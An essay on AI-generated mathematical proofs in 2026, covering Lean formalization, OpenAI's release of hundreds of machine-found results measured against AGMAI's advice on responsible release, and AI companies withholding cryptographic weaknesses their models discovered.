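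This use of AI mostly fits the declaration, whose drafters also encourage formal proofs where feasible. It shows that AI can reduce referees' work as well as add to it. Taylor's method requires a commercial model to write the Lean code, but other people can check the proof with free software, without the company's involvement. Very large proofs are a partial exception. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a much larger one.

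Others value certainty more than the declaration seems to. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. An engineer who relies on a theorem about fluids needs it to be true but may never read the proof. A correct proof that nobody can explain is worth much less to a student than to that engineer.

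Even people who have spent years on formal proof do not want AI to formalize everything at once. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about a coordinated effort but think a hasty one would probably do "lasting damage". One risk is that a later project builds on thousands of definitions that nobody has read, and one bad definition affects everything built on it. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and recommended that subject experts guide the building of formal libraries. They also want universities to change what they reward and to put students and early-career mathematicians first (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026).

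### Which worries the later proofs answer

The later proofs largely resolve the worry about reliability, at least where the formal statement is short and familiar. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because experts had agreed on the Lean statement beforehand. The drafters were right to worry about translation, as the 38 OpenAI theorems show, but readers can address this by comparing the code with the paper, which usually takes far less time than checking the proof.

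The drafters also told policymakers not to believe the hype, since companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. That incentive remains, but a government that dismissed the companies' claims about mathematics in June would have been badly wrong by November. Consulting mathematicians is still good advice, partly because they could have told that government when the claims were true.

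A machine-checked proof still doesn't settle attribution or show that the problem was worth solving. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the 4,000 problems the company had given its model. At least three were of the highest theoretical interest. However, the team's figure of 90 from the "top 500" open problems relies on a ranking by AI systems. If departments began to judge mathematicians by such lists, the fear expressed in the declaration about who sets the direction of research would come true.

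Announcing a result by press release does harm when the evidence is missing. Alpöge bypassed journals, but he gave everyone the complete proof, which is more than most peer-reviewed papers provide. On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it published the manuscripts 15 days later. In the meantime, a doctoral student who had spent two years on an open problem could not know whether to continue.

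The proofs arguably make the worry about understanding worse. When AI-generated proofs were unreliable, somebody had to understand each one before anyone would believe it. Lean removes that need by checking proofs mechanically, so people who want humans to understand a proof now have to ask for that separately and find someone to pay for it.

### What AI companies want

Solving a famous mathematical problem is convincing evidence of what a company's model can do, because the problem is hard and outsiders can check the answer. OpenAI's science page quotes the mathematician Noga Alon calling one of the company's results "an outstanding achievement". The Leiden group points out that mathematics is also useful for training models, including models for other purposes, because a computer can check formal proofs without human help and so provide almost unlimited feedback.

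Companies also want customers. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, from the summer of 2026, says about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics. OpenAI is offering 100,000 researchers free access to its leading public models. The first 10,000 were to start that summer and the rest by the end of 2027. The programme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research. OpenAI does not train on participants' data by default.

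The offer serves both scientists and the company. OpenAI wants faster discovery, and a biologist with no budget for AI gets a powerful tool. The company also gets feedback from experts and probably future customers who have learned to use its products.

It could also narrow the gap between researchers who can afford AI and those who can't, though less than one might expect from the headline number. Each approved researcher may invite four collaborators, who count towards the 100,000. If every approved researcher invited four, only 20,000 people would get in through their own applications. Applicants must also work at an institution with a high level of research activity, so Liam Price, the amateur whose prompt led to the primitive-sets paper, would not qualify.

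OpenAI says its strategy is "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention" or to solve them all itself. Within a few months it had given thousands of open problems to a model that outside mathematicians could not use. Leaving the choice of problems to others and using a model on open problems are each reasonable on their own, but the second makes mathematicians compete with the company that supplies their tools.

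### OpenAI and its critics

Good relations with scientists have been harder to achieve. Palazzolo notes in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that mathematicians accused OpenAI in September of trying to upstage them on a very hard problem. The company then approached several leading mathematicians about an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, stresses that members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public.

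The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would involve and received more than 600 replies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026) advises that a mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it and give talks in the usual way. If nobody fully understands it, the company should search the literature for related ideas, produce a readable version and pay for the work of understanding it. Existing non-profit institutions would decide who gets the money, so that companies could not direct the research.

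OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later. The table compares some of the group's advice with Leech and colleagues' account of the release.

| AGMAI's advice | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for every result | Done for ten results |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | 372 solved at least in part, out of 4,000 |
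| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own code repository |

The success rate is especially useful because it lets readers judge the model by its failures as well as its successes. The missing prompts are harder to excuse, since the company could easily have published them.

The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also accused the company of ignoring AGMAI, which had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. But AGMAI also said that companies with significant results should release them as soon as possible. AHM's criticism is therefore fair about the testing but weaker about the publication. Once OpenAI had the proofs, keeping them secret would have left people working on problems it had already solved.

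OpenAI left most of the explaining to others, which is a better objection than the association's further point that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Nobody needs permission to solve an open problem, and mathematicians would spend years celebrating a person who solved 372 of them.

OpenAI could easily afford to pay experts to understand and rewrite the 372 results. If each took an expert two weeks, the total would be about 15 years of work. At $150,000 a year, that would cost roughly $2.3 million, less than 1% of what OpenAI has promised to outside research. Major results could take far longer. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved…* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September mathematicians were still struggling with the company's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

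OpenAI changed its approach for the October announcement that included local smoothing. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand its results and advise on how to release them. They recommended three different methods. IT Home's *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (2026, in Chinese), which relays interviews by The Verge, describes them:

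- OpenAI published the mathematics at once and left researchers to organise themselves.
- It would set up an outside group to interpret a result in theoretical computer science.
- It held back a result in physics until a team of external experts decided how to release it.

Researchers told The Verge that the results deserved to be taken seriously, but many were irritated. They wanted the whole field to help verify them and asked why OpenAI should choose the experts who controlled the process. Their complaint applies mainly to the physics result, because anyone could read the mathematics. But a shepherd who sees a proof early can start writing the first explanation before rivals know the proof exists. AGMAI had tried to prevent this by recommending that the community, not the companies, lead the work of understanding results.

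### When companies withhold a result

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies say the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer encryption standards that should resist quantum computers.

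Five days earlier, Anthropic had openly published four papers reporting results that an internal Claude model found in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of those newer standards. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards.

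The difference between the two decisions is defensible. Publishing the lattice papers lets experts test systems the world is about to rely on, and gives nobody a way to break the current standards. The withheld findings concern cryptography already in use. If a criminal group could exploit a published method within two months, and a hospital needed eight months to replace its encryption, immediate publication would leave the hospital exposed for six months.

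Secrecy protects the hospital only until someone else finds the same weakness. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others could too. The joint statement notes that American laboratories are not the only ones. Withholding the methods therefore makes sense as a way to gain time. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

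The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Outsiders cannot check the findings, and an organisation with ten systems to replace doesn't know which is most urgent. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. This offers some reassurance about accuracy, but the agency learned the details from the US government and cannot share them.

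The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Yet they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Academic cryptographers routinely look for such attacks, because people come to trust a system that withstands them. Unless the companies exempt these researchers, the safeguards will slow the research that Goldwasser defends.

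Withholding the dates also makes credit hard to assign. If a doctoral student independently finds one of the weaknesses next spring, nobody outside the companies and the government will know who found it first. The companies could solve this without helping attackers by depositing a dated, sealed account of each discovery with an independent body. They could also set a date for opening it, after most users have had time to switch, but the joint statement doesn't include one.
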